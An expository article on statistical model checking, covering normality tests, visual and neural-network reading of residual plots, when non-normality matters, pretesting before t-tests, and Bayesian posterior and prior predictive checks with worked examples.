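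The paper concludes that the tests are too sensitive and often reject models over departures that hardly matter. But all of these models were wrong, so the tests were right to reject them. People let so many of them pass, and whether they were right to do so depends on how much harm the faults would do, which the experiment did not measure. The paper judges the faults mostly by how serious they look in example plots, which favours human judgement from the start, and it says further work is needed to establish how much departure is too much.

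People sometimes reject more often than tests do. Loy and colleagues ran line-ups of quantile plots with 674 people, using 24 real samples from distributions with heavier tails than the normal. People rejected normality for 12 of the samples, Shapiro–Wilk for 8, and three other standard tests for 4 or 5 each. In one case, 23 of 26 viewers picked out a sample to which Shapiro–Wilk gave a p-value of 0.23.

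Much of the viewers' advantage over the tests probably came from how the experimenters scaled the simulated samples. They based the scale on the middle half of the real data, which extreme values barely affect. The tests used the ordinary variance, which extreme values inflate, so heavy tails looked less unusual. When Loy and colleagues redrew the line-up for that sample using the ordinary variance, they thought the real plot no longer stood out, though they did not test this on viewers.

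Human judgement is less reliable without simulated plots for comparison. In *Beware of Validation by Eye*, Braun and colleagues (2024) showed people scatterplots of 100 points, each with a line drawn through it, and asked whether the line was too steep, too flat or about right. These people were less accurate than others who drew their own lines, and they tended to accept lines that were too steep. They seemed to consider the shortest distance from each point to the line, whereas least squares uses the vertical distance.

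Plotting residuals around a horizontal line ought to help, since the shortest distance from a point to the line is then the vertical distance. When Loy and colleagues tried the equivalent for quantile plots, people did worse. The viewers paid too much attention to points just outside a shaded band, often in the middle of the plot.

### Automated plot reading

Line-ups need a supply of fresh viewers, so few analysts will run one for every regression. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to judge the plots instead. They simulated 80,000 residual plots from regressions with known faults and calculated how far the distribution of the residuals was from what a correct model would give. The network learned to predict this distance from an image of the plot, and images of 32 by 32 pixels worked best. To get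 a p-value, the analyst compares the predicted distance for the real plot with those for plots simulated from the fitted model.

On the line-ups from the earlier experiment, the network's decisions matched those of the Breusch–Pagan test 86% of the time for unequal variance, and those of the RESET test 80% of the time for curvature the model missed. They matched people's decisions 68% of the time for unequal variance and 67% for missed curvature. The network rejected fewer models than the tests did when the faults were small, and more than people did overall.

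In one example, a correct model with a skewed predictor produced a fan-shaped residual plot. Breusch–Pagan rejected the model with a p-value of 0.046, and the network did not. This is weak evidence against the test, since a 5% test should reject one correct model in 20. In a stronger example, the residuals formed the outline of a dinosaur. The network rejected the model, as any human viewer would, while RESET and Breusch–Pagan both gave p-values above 0.3. Shapiro–Wilk also rejected it, but its p-value does not show the pattern in the residuals.

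The group has since released the network as free software, which Li, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi*. By default it scores the real plot, 100 simulated plots and 100 plots from refitting the model to resampled data. The resampled plots indicate how much the score might vary. For a regression of cars' stopping distances on their speeds, the real plot scores 3.16 and the simulated ones average 1.27, giving a p-value of 0.04.

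The network learned only from ordinary linear regressions, but in a demonstration it detected a missing squared term in a Poisson regression, a model for counts, with a p-value of 0.01. Li and colleagues warn that the network works on another kind of model only if residual plots from a correct model of that kind look like those from a correct linear regression. Otherwise, analysts need to train their own network.

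## When a failed test of normality matters

When a model's residuals fail a normality test, whether its results can be trusted depends on how the model is used. Non-normal errors badly damage some uses and hardly affect others, and the central limit theorem explains most of the difference.

### Why means and slopes usually survive

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is approximately normal even if the values themselves are not, provided their variance is finite. The t-test, which compares the means of two groups, depends mainly on the averages being roughly normal, so the individual values don't have to be normal.

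The normal approximation improves as the sample grows. The skewness of an average of n values is the skewness of a single value divided by √n. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, produces many small values and a few large ones, and its skewness is 2. An average of 25 such values has a skewness of 0.4, and an average of 100 has a skewness of 0.2.

A regression slope is also a kind of average. With one predictor, the least-squares estimate equals the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors:

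estimated slope = β₁ + Σ wᵢεᵢ, where wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

The sum is close to normal if many observations carry similar weight. If one point lies far out in x, as in Anscombe's set IV, its error dominates the sum and there is little averaging.

### Where the theorem gives little help

Tests that compare variances are much more sensitive to non-normality than tests that compare means. A sample variance is an average of squared deviations, so in large samples it too is approximately normal. But its own variance is about σ⁴(K − 1)/n, where K is the kurtosis of the data, and the standard tests assume that K is 3, the value for normal data. If K is 5, the variance of the sample variance is twice what the tests assume, however large the sample.

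Box showed in 1953 how non-normality affects Bartlett's test, which checks whether several groups have equal variances. According to Hatchavanich, in large samples the statistic behaves like (K − 1)/2 times the chi-squared variable that the test assumes, where K is the kurtosis of the data. When K is 5 and the variances are equal, a test that should reject 5% of the time rejects about 17% of the time for two groups and 49% for ten. Uniformly distributed data have a K of 1.8, and the two-group test then rejects only 0.2% of the time, so it will often miss real differences.

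Box, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced this work to a summer job in 1947 at a chemical company whose laboratory tested rubber and plastics. He doubted that breaking strength could be normally distributed, because it depends on a material's weakest point. He found that tests on means were far less sensitive to non-normality than tests on variances, and he called the less sensitive tests "robust". Kafadar, in *John Tukey and Robustness*, also thinks the word first appeared in this paper.

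Some analysts ran Bartlett's test to check that variances were equal before comparing means. Bartlett's test is more sensitive to non-normality than the comparison of means, so Box likened this to "putting to sea in a rowing boat" to find out whether the water was calm enough for an ocean liner. Biologists have continued to make the mistake of comparing variances with tests that assume normality, according to Hosken et al., who saw it repeatedly as editors and reviewers.

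Predictions for single cases also need the right distribution. *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets* (Lumley, Diehr and colleagues, 2002) used the yearly outpatient costs of 6,918 people in a Washington State insurance plan. The mean was $389, the standard deviation $895 and the skewness 8.8. A sample of 487 people with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 95% interval for the mean of about $310 to $468, which is reasonable. But the 95% interval for one person's cost, calculated from a normal distribution, is −$1,365 to $2,143, and nobody has a negative cost. A larger sample would not fix this, because one person's cost is not an average.

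When the data have heavy tails, the central limit theorem needs a larger sample to give a good approximation, or doesn't apply at all. The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that it has no mean, and an average of a thousand Cauchy values varies as much as a single value. With milder tails, a t-test usually keeps its false-positive rate, the share of tests that reject when there is no real difference, but it loses power because an extreme value raises the standard deviation along with the mean. If one value in a sample grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the t-statistic for testing whether the mean is zero approaches 1 in absolute value, which is too small to be significant.

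### How large a sample is enough

Lumley and colleagues treated the 6,918 people as a population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. For every sample, they regressed cost on age, sex, self-rated health and type of health plan, and checked whether the 95% intervals contained the population values. In samples of about 65 people, the intervals contained the population value 90% of the time for age and 89% of the time for self-rated health.

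They concluded that least squares performed well from about 500 people upwards, which is a little generous. At 487 people the interval for age covered only 90%, so a test of age at the 5% level would have given false positives about 10% of the time. At 1,297 people coverage was 93%. Skewness may not be the only cause, because costs also varied more in the groups with higher average costs, which violates the assumption of equal variances. The University of Melbourne's *Worried about Normality?* gives 120 observations as a conservative threshold, but these data show that it is not always safe.

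Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, isolated the effect of shape. They took ten distributions, including yes-or-no data and some very skewed ones, and used each as the outcome and as the predictor, which makes 100 combinations. For each combination and sample size they simulated 50,000 data sets with no relationship between the two variables. With a 5% test, the false-positive rates were as follows:

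| Observations | Lowest rate among the 100 combinations | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 5.2% |

At ten observations, only four combinations had clearly raised false-positive rates, and in all four both variables were prone to extreme values. An outlier in y seriously distorts the fit when it coincides with an outlier in x, because the point then has high leverage. Very small p-values are also less reliable than the table suggests. With 100 observations and the most skewed distribution for both variables, one data set in 1,000 gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, although x and y were unrelated.

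These results are good evidence that non-normality alone rarely produces false positives in regression, but they are weaker evidence about power. Knief and Forstmeier found that, in samples of 100 or more, least squares had nearly the same power on non-normal data as on normal data. They did not test whether a method suited to heavy tails would have had more power on the same non-normal data. This omission matters in fields such as psychology, where *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* describes a survey of 440 educational and psychometric measures, almost all of them significantly non-normal.

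### Testing for normality first

Many researchers use a normality test to choose their main test. If the data pass, they run a t-test. If not, they run the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. *The impact of the emoTICare program on socioemotional adjustment and psychological well-being*, a study of adolescents with diabetes, used this two-stage procedure.

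Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated testing for normality before comparing two groups of 10 to 50 observations each. Both groups came from the same exponential, uniform or normal distribution, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. With 30 exponential observations per group and no normality test, the t-test gave 4.7% false positives. Among pairs of samples in which each group had passed a 5% Shapiro–Wilk test, it gave 15%. Among pairs that had passed a single normality test on the residuals of both groups together, it gave 61%.

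Exponential samples usually have a long right tail. The ones that pass a normality test are unusual, and the t-test's reference distribution does not describe them. However, few pairs pass. The overall false-positive rate averages the two branches of the procedure:

overall rate = P(pass) × (t-test's rate after a pass) + P(fail) × (rank test's rate after a fail)

With ten observations per group and pooled residuals, the error rate was 9.6% among pairs that passed the normality test and 3.4% among those that failed. The overall rate was 5.5%, which implies that about a third of the pairs passed. With 30 per group, the t-test was wrong 61% of the time, but so few pairs reached it that the overall rate was 4.8%. The overall rate was between 4.7% and 5.6% in every setting that Rochon and colleagues tried.

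They concluded that testing for normality first, then using the result to choose between the t-test and the rank test, is formally incorrect, mostly harmless and unnecessary. It did reduce power in one case, where one exponential distribution had twice the mean of the other and each group had 30 observations. The t-test detected the difference 72% of the time and the rank test 61%. The two-stage procedure also detected it 61% of the time, because it correctly rejected normality and so used the less powerful rank test.

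Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, pointed out that Rochon and colleagues had not included a heavy-tailed distribution. Their own simulation did, with groups of 20 and 30 observations whose means differed by 1, and 100,000 runs per setting. They used Welch's version of the t-test, which does not assume equal variances. The power of each method was:

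| Distribution | Welch's t-test | Rank test | Two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Heavy-tailed (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| Exponential | 66% | 51% | 52% |
| Mildly skewed | 91% | 92% | 93% |

All the false-positive rates were between 4.5% and 5.3%, with the two-stage procedure at the top of the range. The normality test usually rejected both the heavy-tailed and the exponential data, so the procedure usually used the rank test for both. The rank test was the right choice for the heavy-tailed data but the wrong one for the exponential data. A test of normality cannot separate the two distributions, because both are non-normal. This is a good reason to follow Fay and Proschan's advice, quoted in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), that the choice between these two tests "should not be based on a test of normality".

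Switching tests can also change the question. The t-test compares means, whereas the rank test assesses whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. Lumley and colleagues cite a study of asthma patients in which the group on steroids had lower average medical costs, yet its costs were significantly higher by a rank test. An insurer paying the total bill needs to compare means, however skewed the costs are.

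Shamsudheen and Hennig still think that pretesting can help, under four conditions. The standard test must be clearly better when its assumption holds, and the alternative clearly better when it does not, because otherwise the analyst could always use the same test. The pretest must be good at telling these situations apart. Its result must also be nearly independent of the main tests' results, so that selecting samples by pretest result does not distort the main tests' error rates.

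They proved that if these conditions hold and a field produces both kinds of data, the two-stage procedure has more power than either test alone for some mixture of the two. The gain may be small. By the figures in the table, if 92% of data sets were normal and 8% heavy-tailed, the procedure would have 90.6% power, against 89.4% for either test. With an even split, the power would be 82.6% for the procedure, 82.5% for the rank test and 75.4% for the t-test. An analyst who always used the rank test would lose very little power.

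### The case for testing assumptions

Statisticians' advice on normality varies widely. Knief and Forstmeier quote two examples. Gelman and Hill's textbook ranks normal errors as the least important regression assumption and does not recommend checking for them. A paper by Osborne and Waters lists normality among four assumptions researchers should always test.

The econometrician Aris Spanos has developed the fullest defence of testing. His misspecification tests check whether the data look typical of the assumed model, while the main test assumes the model is correct and concerns the value of a parameter. Spanos argues that the two "pose very different questions to data", so the analyst can establish the model first and then use it as if no check had taken place. If the model fails, he prefers to build a new one that accounts for the failure, for example by adding a term for correlated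 errors, rather than switch to a method with weaker assumptions.

Spanos also warns against testing assumptions one at a time, because each misspecification test relies on assumptions of its own. In the earlier line-up experiment, for example, Shapiro–Wilk rejected normal errors because the model lacked a curve.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives misspecification tests a similar role. She holds that a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. A significance test cannot provide this support if its assumptions are badly wrong, but the analyst can test those assumptions too.

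Hennig has described how checking a true assumption can make it false, which he and Shamsudheen call the misspecification paradox. Suppose the errors really are normal and the analyst keeps only the samples that pass a 5% normality test. A normal distribution produces failing samples 5% of the time, but the kept samples include none, so they no longer follow the assumed distribution.

For normal data the paradox is harmless, because the shape of the standardized residuals is independent of the sample's mean and standard deviation. In simulations by Rochon and colleagues, t-tests on normal data that had passed the check gave between 4.5% and 5.4% false positives. This supports Spanos, but only where the model was right. For exponential data that had passed, the rates were 15% and 61%, so the normality check and the t-test were far from independent. In Spanos's defense, such data seldom pass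 a good test, which is why the overall rates stayed near 5%.

A second weakness is that it is unclear how far passing a misspecification test rules out violations that would spoil the main test. Shamsudheen and Hennig know of no results on how severe these tests are, in Mayo's sense. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* adds that the tests do not show how plausible the assumption is.

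Lumley and colleagues note that normality tests have low power in small samples, where the shape of the distribution matters, and high power in large ones, where it hardly does. The mildly skewed residuals in the Jarque–Bera example began to fail at 277 observations, a sample large enough for the central limit theorem to make that much skewness unimportant for a mean. Some simulation studies recommend running the normality test at a level of 15% or 20%. This improves its power in small samples, but it also makes the test reject more often in large samples over departures that hardly matter.

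*AgroDesign* (2026), a Python package for agricultural experiments, treats conclusions as statistically valid only if tests do not reject the model's assumptions. In a very large field trial, a trivial departure from normality could therefore be enough for the package to treat the conclusions as invalid. *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing* recommends plots and measures of the size of the departure, which at least help distinguish a large departure from a small one detected because the sample was large. The analyst still has to know how large a departure would make the main analysis unreliable.

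### Unequal variances and dependence

Violations of other assumptions usually do more damage. In an example that Knief and Forstmeier cite, a t-test that assumes equal variances compares groups of 15 and 5 observations, and the smaller group has ten times the variance of the larger. If the variances are 1 and 10, the test pools them and estimates the standard error of the difference as about 0.89, but the true value is 1.44. The false-positive rate is 23%. Groups of 1,500 and 500 would still give about 20%, because more data doesn't correct the pooled formula.

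Testing for equal variances first is not a good remedy. Shamsudheen and Hennig's review cites work showing that the usual test for equal variances is ineffective at finding the differences that matter, and most of the simulation studies it covers favour using Welch's test every time. Welch's test loses very little power when the variances are equal. In a regression, robust standard errors serve a similar purpose.

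Dependence between observations is often a worse problem than non-normality, and testing for some kinds of dependence is useful. In a 1984 simulation study that the review describes, King and Giles tested a regression for correlated errors and then chose between the ordinary t-test and one that allows for correlation. This procedure did about as well as the better t-test in each situation. The result fits Shamsudheen and Hennig's conditions, since each t-test was clearly better in the situation it was designed for.

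Other kinds of dependence leave no such trace. Knief and Forstmeier imagine a butterfly that lays 50 eggs on a plant of one species and then 50 on a plant of another. Counting the eggs as 100 independent choices gives a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.60 for the butterfly's preference for the first species. But the butterfly landed only twice, and two choices give an interval of 0.01 to 0.99.

The same mistake can affect models designed for counts. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, and clustering makes the variance larger. When Knief and Forstmeier fitted Poisson models to five kinds of data that were not Poisson, the false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 55%, while ordinary regression on the same data stayed close to 5%. They consider ordinary regression safer for researchers without much statistical training who want to test whether an effect exists. They are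 more cautious about using it to estimate the size of an effect, because a straight line can predict negative counts.

A quasi-Poisson model, which estimates the extra variance from the data, brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. This works only if the data contain enough separate clusters to estimate how much they vary. With a single butterfly, totals of 50 and 50 could come from 100 choices or from two, so the analyst has to know how she lays her eggs.

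## How a posterior predictive check works

A record of the order in which the butterfly laid her eggs would show how many choices she made. Two choices would produce one switch between plants, whereas 100 independent choices at even odds would produce about 50. A posterior predictive check makes this kind of comparison by simulation. The analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the observed data.

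### The steps

The analyst needs a model, including a prior, and a test quantity T(y), such as the number of switches. The check then goes as follows.

1. Fit the model to the real data y, which gives the posterior distribution p(θ | y).
2. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
3. With that value of θ, simulate a replicated data set yʳᵉᵖ of the same size as the real one.
4. Compute T(yʳᵉᵖ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and see where T(y) falls among the simulated values.

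Steps 2 and 3 produce draws from the posterior predictive distribution. The formula is the one for predicting new data, applied to a whole data set:

p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

All the trials in one replicated data set must share the same θ. Drawing a fresh θ for every trial would make the replications as narrow as the plug-in predictions, with a standard deviation of 2.2 successes instead of 2.9.

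The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a replication gives a test quantity at least as large as the observed one:

p = P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y)

To estimate the posterior predictive p-value from S replications, the analyst counts those with T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) and divides by S. A value near 1 is as much a warning as a value near 0, because it means T(y) is unusually small. If the true p-value is 0.03, an estimate from 10,000 replications will typically be off by about 0.002.

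An estimated p-value of zero means only that no replication reached the observed value. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for a widely used program for fitting Bayesian models, gives an example using counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson model with that mean has a standard deviation of only 2.2. The p-value for the mean was 0.49, but no replication had a standard deviation as large as that of the real data.

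The check takes little extra computing. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) points out that Bayesians usually fit complex models by drawing from the posterior anyway, and that one set of replications can be used for any number of test quantities. The same set can be used for discrepancies, which are measures of misfit that depend on θ as well as the data.

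### An average of classical p-values

If the analyst knew θ, there would be no need for a posterior. The p-value would be the classical one, P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | θ), calculated at the known value. Since θ is unknown, each value of θ gives its own classical p-value, and the predictive integral combines them:

p = ∫ P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The posterior predictive p-value is therefore an average of classical p-values, weighted by the posterior probability of θ. For some test quantities, the classical p-value is the same whatever θ is, so averaging makes no difference. This was true of the rescaled residuals in the line-ups for normal regression, where the unknown parameters dropped out. For most test quantities in most models, the classical p-value changes with θ.

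### Twenty trials in order

The 7 successes in 20 trials have so far had no order. In the sequence that the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* uses, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, two ones come first, followed by five zeros, five more ones and finally eight zeros.

The binomial model ignores the order of the observations, so with a uniform prior the posterior is still Beta(8, 14). Suppose the first draw from it is θ = 0.42. The analyst simulates 20 independent trials with that chance of success, records the number of ones and the number of switches between 0 and 1, and repeats this for the next draw.

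The real sequence has 7 ones, and about 59% of replications have 7 or more. It has 3 switches, after the second, seventh and twelfth trials. Replications average 8.4 switches, and only about 3% have 3 or fewer. (The formula with "at least as large" gives 0.98 for the switches, which is the same finding seen from the other end.) In this small example it is possible to calculate the classical p-values behind these figures exactly:

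| Chance of success, θ | Chance of 7 or more ones | Chance of 3 or fewer switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Averaged over Beta(8, 14) | 0.59 | 0.029 |

The average for the switches is more than twice the value at the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ = 0.35. Low values of θ raise the average because a sequence with very few ones cannot have many switches.

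So the model fits the total but not the order. The good fit to the total is unsurprising, because the analyst estimated the model's one parameter from that total and the replications were bound to centre near it. The number of switches tests independence, which the analyst assumed when fitting the model.

If the process behind the trials is stable, the model's estimate of the proportion, about 0.36, can still serve as an estimate of how often success occurs, but its 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.57 is probably too narrow. If the trials were independent, neighbouring results would differ with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.455. They differed in 3 of 19 cases, or 0.158, which implies a correlation between neighbours of about 1 − 0.158/0.455 = 0.65. If each result depends only on the one before, this correlation makes the variance of the observed proportion about four times as large. The 20 trials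 then carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the interval should be roughly twice as wide. This is a rough figure, since a correlation estimated from 20 trials is very uncertain.

The model is worse at predicting the next trial. It gives success a probability of 36%, but the sequence ends in a run of zeros, and only one of the 12 zeros before the last trial was followed by a 1.

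The check does not show why there were so few switches. Nalborczyk, in *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, applies the same test to a psychology study with 90 half-hour appointments in a week. In his data, 55 participants turned up and 35 did not. There were 28 switches between presence and absence, against an average of 42 in the replications, and fewer than 1% of replications had 28 or fewer. He thinks the chance of turning up varied with the time of day and was lowest early in the morning, around lunchtime and late in the afternoon. He does not suggest that participants influenced one another. Either a drifting chance of success or trials that influence one another can produce too few switches, and the remedy depends on which it is.

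In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) interprets the p-value simply as the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data. It isn't a classical error rate, and the Stan manual puts "p-values" in quotation marks because they are generally not uniformly distributed even when the model is right.

### What a replication holds fixed

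To simulate the experiment again, the analyst has to decide which parts stay the same. Gelman and colleagues describe the posterior predictive replication as what would happen if today's experiment were run again tomorrow with the same model and the same unknown θ. The analyst draws θ from its posterior because its value is unknown, not because it changes between today and tomorrow.

The sample size usually stays fixed too. In a regression, the predictors normally keep their original values, and the analyst simulates only the outcomes. In one example, Gelman and colleagues checked a model of deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy. The model assumed that the death rate rises with age, and faster at older ages. Their replications kept the number of people insured at each age and varied only the number of deaths, because the model described mortality, not policy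 sales. For the oldest ages, most replications had more deaths than the real data. The researchers suspected that the company had screened out high-risk older people.

In the 20-trial example, a reasonable analyst might also fix the number of ones at 7. Every arrangement of 7 ones and 13 zeros is then equally likely, whatever θ is. Of the 77,520 arrangements, 164 have 3 or fewer switches, which gives a p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.029. Most of the 0.029 came from replications with no more than two ones. These replications had few switches because they had hardly any ones, which is no evidence about independence. Fixing the total excludes them and so gives a sharper test of order. The third possibility, drawing a new θ from the prior each time, gives a very different answer.

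| What the analyst simulates | Average number of switches | Chance of 3 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| A new θ from the uniform prior | 6.3 | 0.23 |
| The same θ, drawn from the posterior | 8.4 | 0.029 |
| The same θ and exactly 7 ones | 9.1 | 0.002 |

The choice also arises when the data come in groups, such as schools, each with its own parameter. Suppose that schools' true average scores are normally distributed around 500 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a school's observed average has a standard error of 10. A school picked in advance has an observed average of 540. The posterior for its true average is centred on 520, halfway between the population average and the school's observed average. If the analyst simulates new results for the same school, 5% of them reach 540. If the analyst simulates results for new schools from the same population, only 0.2% do.

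The two figures differ because 540 is slightly high for a school whose true average is probably about 520, but very high for a school drawn from this population. Replicating the same school hides part of the problem, because the odd result has already pulled the estimate of that school's true average towards itself. An analyst who doubts that the schools' true averages follow a normal distribution should simulate new schools.

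Gelman and colleagues call the version with new schools a mixed predictive replication. The analyst draws the population parameters from the posterior, as in a posterior predictive check, and draws new parameters for each group. Gelman and colleagues think the analyst should choose between these versions according to which hypothetical replications are of interest.

### Where the method came from

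The idea dates from a 1967 paper by the statistician Irwin Guttman. Donald Rubin applied it in 1981 and gave it a formal Bayesian definition, including the p-value, in his 1984 paper *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Rubin was arguing against a common picture of Bayesian work, in which the statistician puts all the effort into specifying one model in advance and then only has to apply Bayes' theorem. He wanted applied Bayesians to have other tools too, including calculations of how often something would happen if the model were true.

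Andrew Gelman came to the problem through his 1990 doctoral thesis on brain scans. In these scans, detectors around the head count gamma rays, and the analyst reconstructs an image from the counts. One scan had 22,464 counts, which the model treated as Poisson. The usual measure of misfit, the sum of the squared standardized residuals, was about 30,000. A correct model would almost never give more than 23,000, so the model had clearly failed.

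If a better model had brought the figure down to 22,000 or 20,000, it would have been hard to judge whether the model fit. A model with many fitted parameters should match its data more closely than one with few, so the classical test adjusts its reference distribution for the number of parameters. This image had more unknown values than counts, but none of the values could be negative, and it was unclear how many free parameters that amounted to. Gelman and colleagues saw no workable classical reference distribution for such cases. Simulating from the posterior provides a reference distribution for any test quantity and any Bayesian model with a proper posterior, meaning one whose total probability is 1.

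This generality helps explain why the method spread. According to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), it is the most commonly used kind of predictive check.

### Prior and posterior checks compared

Between Guttman's paper and Rubin's, Box published a rival in 1980, the prior predictive check. It differs from the steps above in one respect, which is that the analyst draws θ from the prior instead of the posterior. The replications then come from

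p(yʳᵉᵖ) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ) dθ

which is the distribution that Box wrote as p(y | A). His general measure of surprise is the probability that a replication would be as improbable as the real data, or more so.

A prior predictive check is good at exposing a bad prior because it predicts the data from the prior alone. In Box's example, the prior for a success rate was centred on 0.2 and 8 of 10 trials succeeded. The prior predictive probability of so many successes was 0.13%. The posterior predictive probability was higher, at 2.6%, because the data had already been used to update the prior.

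The contrast grows with more data. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the same prior gives a posterior mean of 0.79, and the posterior predictive probability of 800 or more successes is about 0.27, so the posterior check no longer detects the bad prior. Whether that is a defect depends on the aim of the check, because the prior now has almost no influence on the estimate.

Box also used his check on a published ridge regression, a method that pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose prior gives most of its probability to small coefficients, and a stronger prior pulls them more. The analysts had chosen an amount of pulling that looked sensible. Box's check gave a probability below 1%, so the data conflicted with the prior that this choice implied.

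A vague prior makes the prior check much worse at testing the rest of the model. With a uniform prior, every total from 0 to 20 ones has the same predictive probability, so no total can count against the model. In the table above, the prior check gives 0.23 even for the number of switches, because a uniform prior makes nearly constant sequences quite likely, and these have few switches. The check therefore misses a real failure of independence.

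A vague prior can also make a good model look bad in a prior predictive check. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which has a uniform prior from −100,000 to 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the largest in absolute value is 8.1. In the posterior check, 149 of 1,000 replications had a larger maximum, so 8.1 is unremarkable. In the prior check, almost every replication has a maximum in the thousands, so 8.1 looks absurdly small. They write that the posterior check treats the prior as "an outmoded first guess", while the prior check treats it as the true distribution of the parameters. Many analysts choose a vague prior for convenience and do not mean it as a serious description, so the posterior check is the fairer test for them. The prior check is also impossible with an improper prior, whose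 total weight is infinite, because θ cannot be drawn from it.

Analysts now often run a prior predictive check, which uses no data, to see whether their prior implies anything ridiculous. Stan's example is a model of football scores in which each team has its own scoring rate. A standard reference book recommends a very wide prior for such rates, with an average of 50,000 goals a match. In 20 matches simulated between two teams under this prior, 19 had a winning margin of more than 100 goals.

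Data soon correct this for teams that have played. If a team has scored 15 goals in 10 matches, its posterior mean is 1.55 goals a match, and a posterior predictive check on its scores would reveal no problem with the prior. For a team that has not played yet, the same fitted model still predicts an average of 50,000 goals a match.

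## Choosing which features of the data to check

A check on a team's scores misses the absurd football prior because those scores have already determined the team's estimated rate. Something similar happens whenever a test quantity closely follows a parameter that the model estimates from the data. Suppose a model treats the observations as normal with a known standard deviation and puts a flat prior on the mean. The posterior for the mean is centred on the sample average, and so are the averages of the replicated data sets. Half of them are above the real average, so the posterior predictive p-value is exactly 0.5, even if the data are badly skewed or form two separate clumps.

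In this model the average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in the data about the parameter. In the binomial model, the number of successes is a sufficient statistic. According to *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply in a debate about checking models for grouped data, a sufficient statistic is "virtually useless for model checking".

A model with more parameters matches more features automatically. A normal model with an unknown standard deviation reproduces the standard deviation as well as the average. The Poisson model has only one parameter, which is why checking the standard deviation revealed its failure in the earlier example. The Stan manual advises choosing test quantities that measure something other than how well a parameter fits.

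For example, data sets simulated from a normal model fitted to the 6,918 outpatient costs would match their mean and standard deviation. But about a third of the simulated costs would be negative, and the lowest in each data set would be around −$3,000. The minimum is therefore a good test quantity here.

An overall measure of fit can also miss an obvious fault. In an example from *The Posterior Predictive Null*, the data are points on a plane that form three clusters. Models with one, two, three and four clusters all passed a check based on the log likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the model, even though the check used data held out of the fit. The models with too few clusters had made their clusters wide enough to cover all the points.

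### Features that affect the conclusions

Gelman and colleagues argued in 1996 that, since virtually all models are wrong, analysts should mainly check the features that matter to the problem. One of their examples is estimating a population total from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models, such as the log-normal, reproduced the sample total poorly and gave poor estimates of the population total. The same models could estimate the population median very well. A total depends heavily on a few very large values, which hardly affect the median.

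In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman and colleagues recommend checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the most important questions. They also suggest comparing real and simulated data within groups that the model ignores. For instance, *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018), a paper on models of people's choices, suggests checking a model of who travels by bicycle against the number of cyclists in each region, even if the model has no regional term.

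Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery, commenting on the 1996 paper by Gelman and colleagues, grouped women by how many children they already had to check a model of births in an Iranian province. For women with one child, 64% of replications had fewer births than the real data and 15% had more. For women with two children, the figures were reversed. Neither result is extreme, but a larger analysis of the whole country led Raftery and his colleagues to add a term for women with one child.

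Two checks of the same model may also disagree without either being wrong. Rubin, another commentator, imagined two weather forecasting models, one that passes a check on forecasts 7 days ahead but fails at 60 days, and one that does the opposite. He saw no need to discard either, because each is valuable for its own purpose.

When a check finds a misfit, the analyst still has to judge its size in real units. Gelman and colleagues describe a model of US elections used to estimate the advantage of incumbents. In the real data, the incumbent party's candidate lost 12.6% of the elections, while the figure was between 13.0% and 14.3% in 95% of the replications. The difference is statistically significant, but they considered an error of about one percentage point too small to matter for estimating the advantage.

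### Discrepancies

The test quantities above depend only on the data, but many measures of misfit, such as residuals, also depend on the unknown parameters. An analyst could plug in the best estimates of the parameters, but a fair comparison would then require re-estimating them for every replicated data set, which can be slow and, in some models, unreliable.

Gelman and colleagues instead allow the measure to depend on the parameters. They call it a discrepancy, written D(y, θ), and define the p-value as

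p = P(D(yʳᵉᵖ, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y)

Their main example is the chi-squared discrepancy, the sum of the squared standardized residuals:

X²(y, θ) = Σ (yᵢ − E(yᵢ | θ))² / Var(yᵢ | θ)

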